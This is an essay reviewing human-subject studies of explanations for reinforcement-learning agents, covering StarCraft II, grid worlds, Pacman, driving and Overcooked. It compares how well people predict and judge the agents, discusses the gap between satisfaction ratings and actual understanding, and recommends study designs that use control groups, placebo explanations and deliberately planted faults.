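In 2020, Madumal and colleagues tested their causal explanations of a StarCraft II agent on 120 people in four equal groups. Participants watched five short clips, and those in the explanation groups could ask why the agent did or didn't take an action. One group saw a more detailed causal graph, and another read only which variables an action was likely to increase. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action, scoring 2 points for a correct answer and 1 for "I don't know".

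| Explanation | Average score out of 16 | Correct predictions out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 | 5.5 |
| Causal, more detailed | 10.20 | 5.1 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 | 4.5 |
| None | 8.53 | 4.2 |

Causal explanations raised the score by 2.4 points over no explanation, with a 95% interval of 0.5 to 4.3. The width of that interval implies an effect of roughly 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for a study of this kind. Scores were also significantly higher with causal explanations than with relevant variables, so the benefit did not come merely from having something to read. Adding detail to the graph didn't help. People did slightly worse on the half of the test clips that required them to combine causal chains from different training clips.

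Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, trained extra networks called influence predictors alongside an agent, one for each source of reward. Each learns from the agent's experience, with a target like that of Q-learning:

$$U_c(s,a) = |r_c| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s',a')$$

Here $r_c$ is the reward from source $c$. The formula ignores the reward's sign, so a high value means only that the source is near. At a discount factor of 0.9, the predictor for the robot's pit would assign a value of 9 to moving down from B, even if the trained robot never falls in. To explain a choice, a program compares the average influences along the agent's route with those along the route a person expected. It might then write that the expected route passes through regions influenced by dangerous blue obstacles.

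Alabdulkarim and colleagues showed 81 people a small grid world in which the agent could go up or down to reach its goal. Participants did not know which coloured shapes were dangerous. The researchers rigged the first round so that everyone predicted wrongly and had a mistake to correct. Participants then saw the right answer, with or without an explanation, and made two more predictions.

| Explanation | People who got both predictions right |
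|---|---|
| Experiential | 18 of 21 (86%) |
| Average Q-values of the two routes | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| Heat map of state values | 12 of 19 (63%) |
| None | 11 of 20 (55%) |

Guessing would get both right 25% of the time. Only the lead over no explanation was statistically significant, so the study does not show that experiential explanations are better than the other two kinds. The test was also easy for people who got an experiential explanation, because it named the dangerous shape and they needed little else for the next two rounds. A note reading "blue is dangerous" might have worked just as well.

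A study from March 2026 included situations in which the agent failed. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, explain an agent's action by its resemblance to a prototype, a recorded state that is typical of that action. Their method chooses one prototype per action automatically. A wrapper around the trained network then scores each action by how close the current state is to the prototypes, using

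$$\text{sim} = \log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}$$

where $d$ measures how far apart the two are in the network's internal description and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, a distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of 4.6, while a distance of 1 gives only 0.7. The wrapped agent acts on these scores, so the prototypes help determine what it does.

Two groups of 25 people judged whether a car in a driving game would drive safely in 20 scenes. One group saw the prototypes. The other read that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available. The car drove safely in ten familiar scenes, and both groups gave similar ratings for these. It failed in the other ten, which had new road types and red obstacles. There, the group with prototypes gave more accurate ratings, while the other group tended to overestimate the car's safety.

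This is encouraging, because failures are what people most need to anticipate. But Vamshi and Yang report no significance test for the difference, and every unfamiliar scene ended in failure. Someone could therefore have done well by distrusting the car whenever the road looked unfamiliar, without being able to tell which unfamiliar roads it could handle. Mentioning millions of simulations may also have made the comparison group too confident.

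### Describing agents and choosing between them

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) describes a study of 124 people with no background in AI. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four areas at each of 14 decision points. One group saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars (the agent's expected future reward of each type), one saw both and one saw neither. At each decision point, people predicted the agent's target, then saw its choice with their group's explanation, if any. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

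*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* found that only the group shown both saliency maps and reward bars described the agent significantly better than the group shown neither. The reported statistics imply a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. This doesn't show that people need both explanations, because each group had only about 31 people and the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from one. When the groups were pooled, people who had seen reward bars, with or without saliency maps, did significantly better than those who had not. The difference for saliency maps was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.086).

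The reward bars also exposed a fault that SARSA had caused. The agent expected large penalties for harming its allies even when it attacked enemies. All eight people who noticed this had seen reward bars. If the bars made no difference, the chance of this would be about 1 in 256. The evidence that saliency maps gave people a separate insight is weaker. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when close to death, 10 had seen the maps. If the maps made no difference, 10 or more of the 15 would have seen them about 15% of the time.

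Better descriptions did not consistently lead to better predictions. At three decision points, the group with both explanations made the worst predictions and the group with neither made the best. At one of these points, people without explanations could simply reason that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some people with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen. People with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

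Understanding an agent's strategy doesn't always help people choose between agents either. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) tested counterfactual images, which are altered screens meant to show when an agent would have acted differently. The method sorts recorded screens by the action the agent chose and trains a network to turn a screen from one group into a convincing member of another. The network must also be able to reverse the change, which discourages unnecessary alterations.

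In one study, participants saw five screens from each of three Pacman agents trained with different rewards: one for the game's usual points, one for eating power pills and one for surviving. They picked the objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy, scoring up to 3 points. People who saw no counterfactual images averaged 0.80, those who saw images from an older method averaged 1.18, and those who saw images from the new method averaged 1.65. The rank-biserial correlation between the first and last groups was 0.48, meaning that in random pairs with one person from each group, the person who saw the new images would score higher 48 percentage points more often than lower.

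People made this progress even though many of the images were wrong. When Huber and colleagues fed the new images to the three agents, the agents chose the intended action in only 46% to 59% of cases. People may have learned from seeing which objects changed, whether or not the change would have altered the agent's choice.

Part of the gain may also come from how the researchers filtered participants. They recruited 30 people per group, then removed those who never looked at a counterfactual, gave nonsensical answers or rushed. This removed seven people from the new-method group and none from the group without counterfactuals, where the first check didn't apply. The remaining people given counterfactuals may therefore have been more attentive on average.

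Participants also chose which agent should play for them, once to score more points and once to survive longer. Neither kind of counterfactual improved these choices. Huber and colleagues suggest that people needed to know more about Pacman. Many people assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, but a bold agent can earn very high rewards by eating blue ghosts.

### Working with an agent

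During live teamwork, people have to divide their attention between the task and the agent's explanations. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, tested explanations in Overcooked-AI, a cooking game for two players. One part of their agent picks a small job, such as putting an onion in a pot, and another part carries it out. The explanations only announced the job, in text or speech. In a pilot study, constant announcements overwhelmed people, so the final system gave messages only at useful moments, such as when the person was blocking the agent, and waited at least six seconds between them.

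The 38 participants each played four rounds of 80 seconds. People without explanations averaged 125.0 points and people with explanations averaged 114.2, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.136). The study was too small to detect a moderate effect reliably. Still, a large benefit for players like these is unlikely, because the 95% interval calculated from the reported figures runs from about 25 points worse with explanations to 4 points better.

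Most participants were experienced gamers, who may have worked out the agent's habits without help. Several people in the text group did not notice the messages until later rounds. The agent also sometimes switched jobs halfway through, so its announcements did not always match what it did. Scores rose fastest in the group that heard spoken explanations, by 11.2 points per round compared with 5.4 in the group without explanations, but this difference too could have been due to chance. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt to an agent without improving their best performance.

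### Why liking an explanation is weak evidence

People's ratings often don't match what they have learned. The StarCraft II participants with causal explanations predicted more accurately than those without, but did not rate their understanding significantly higher. In the Pacman study, people shown the older counterfactual images had higher strategy scores than people shown none, but were less satisfied (3.20 against 3.77 out of 5).

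The new images, which taught people the most, did not raise satisfaction either. Huber and colleagues tested only whether people with these images were more satisfied than people without them, and got a p-value of 0.996. The opposite test would have given about 0.004, so people with the images were probably less satisfied as well. Some complained about the images' quality, and interpreting them took extra effort.

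People's confidence in their answers can be just as misleading. In the Ms Pacman study of goals, people gave 400 answers after reading a description of the agent's next action, and felt confident or very confident about 220 of them. Only about 28% of those 220 were right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. With videos of similar situations, about 57% of confident answers were right. An engineer who looked only at confidence would have little warning that the descriptions were nearly useless for this task. Similarly, in the study of tree paths put into words, people showed no clear preference between explanations that led to very different accuracy.

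Ratings and performance sometimes agree. In the grid-world study of experiential explanations, 89% of the people who found their explanation useful got both predictions right. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) found that people answered more questions correctly about a team of search-and-rescue agents with its explanations than with a baseline method's, and rated its explanations higher. Researchers can't know in advance whether ratings and performance will agree, so they need to measure both.

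Trust is even harder to interpret, because more of it isn't always better. Madumal and colleagues expected that understanding the StarCraft II agent would lead people to trust it, but found no significant effect. One reason they suggest is that the agent may not have been a trustworthy player. A good explanation of a poor agent should lower trust, so it is more useful to ask whether people rely on an agent when it is right and step in when it is wrong.

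### Comparing how-explanations with why-explanations

Two of the studies tested both how-explanations (saliency maps) and why-explanations (reward bars or charts of expected rewards), asking similar people the same questions.

In the strategy game, reward bars improved people's descriptions by a pooled average of about 0.46 standard deviations, and saliency maps by 0.31. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, and neither kind of explanation was consistently better at helping people predict the next action. At one decision point, everyone who had seen only reward bars predicted the wrong action. The agent's choice there depended on its own health, which the saliency maps could reveal.

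In the Ms Pacman study, people identified the agent's goal more often with expected rewards than with saliency maps, though much of the difference came from one easy goal. Asking people to identify a goal also suited why-explanations, since a goal is what the agent is trying to obtain. Together, the two studies give modest support for using why-explanations to show an agent's goal, but they don't show that why-explanations are better for every purpose.

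Comparing scores from separate studies is much less reliable than comparing groups within one study. Huber and colleagues note that participants achieved 37% of the maximum score with saliency maps in one study, 50% with counterfactual images in their own and 60% with reward decomposition in a third. Each score also depends on the participants, the agents and the difficulty of the questions, so the scores don't reliably rank the types of explanation. The same problem arises in comparing the 86% success rate with experiential explanations, where people chose between two directions, with the 53% for videos in Ms Pacman, where they chose among four goals. Within Huber and colleagues' study, participants got 50% of the points with counterfactuals and 27% without them.

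### What a study needs

A study needs a control group that gets no explanations, to show how well people do without them. At four of the 14 decision points in the strategy game, at least three quarters of the people without explanations predicted correctly, which left little room for improvement. Gyevnar and Towers recommend a control group for every study and suggest that it could sometimes receive a plain description of the agent's next action. The groups should be treated the same in every other way, but in the CausalXRL expert study by Zhang and colleagues, only the control group could look back at earlier states.

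Comparing people who receive explanations with people who don't can't establish whether any benefit comes from an explanation's content or just from receiving one. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) describes an experiment in which people were more willing to grant a request that came with a reason, even a meaningless one. Some studies therefore use a placebo explanation, which looks like a real one but carries no useful information. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) notes that very few studies do this. None of the six studies of agents, in settings from StarCraft II to the cooking game, included a placebo.

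Two studies that did not use reinforcement-learning agents show what researchers can learn from placebo explanations. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), participants judged the size of a prediction model's errors. Some read an explanation written for the case they were judging, and others read a placebo, which was an explanation written for a different case.

| Explanation | Correct judgements | Average confidence |
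|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Written for another case | 45.8% | 3.90 |
| Written for this case | 47.9% | 3.95 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between people given real explanations, placebo explanations or none. Confidence was significantly higher with real explanations than with none, and the increase with placebo explanations narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). Without the placebo condition, the researchers might have credited the rise in confidence to the content of the explanations.

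Comparing explanations with placebos can also show that their content matters. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) reports that people solved puzzles significantly better after useful explanations from an agent than after placebos. They were about equally satisfied with both, so a satisfaction survey alone would not have shown the difference. For game-playing agents, a simple placebo would be a real explanation of a decision in a different state.

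The test should include unfamiliar situations, because people can predict familiar behaviour from memory. The agent should succeed in some of these and fail in others, so that people who are suspicious of it in general are not mistaken for people who understand it. Researchers should decide on their measures and exclusions beforehand. The checklist in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) recommends registering the study publicly, which makes it harder to pick whichever analysis looks best afterwards.

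Planting a fault in an agent gives researchers a known right answer to check participants' answers against. Suppose two robots normally fetch the key through D and then leave through B. One has learned to check its key signal in B, while the other always goes right. Participants could read explanations of both, then say which robot would keep walking into the locked door if it started in B without the key. This test combines a planted fault with an unfamiliar situation, so people can't find the answer just by watching ordinary play.

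*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) used a similar design with two Space Invaders agents, one of which could not see the player's own laser cannon. Participants tried to pick out the flawed agent with and without counterfactual images. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), a simulated car drove normally until an event, such as being in a particular lane beside another car, switched it to a different policy. Thirteen graduate students had to identify the event. This task is closer to real debugging because the students had to work out when the fault occurred, not just which agent had it.

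Researchers may still plant faults that their own method reveals unusually well. In Space Invaders, the counterfactual images changed many objects but did not change the cannon when the agent could not see it, so people only had to notice what stayed the same. Huber and colleagues gave their Pacman agents different rewards instead of hiding an object, so that people had to work out how each agent used what it saw.
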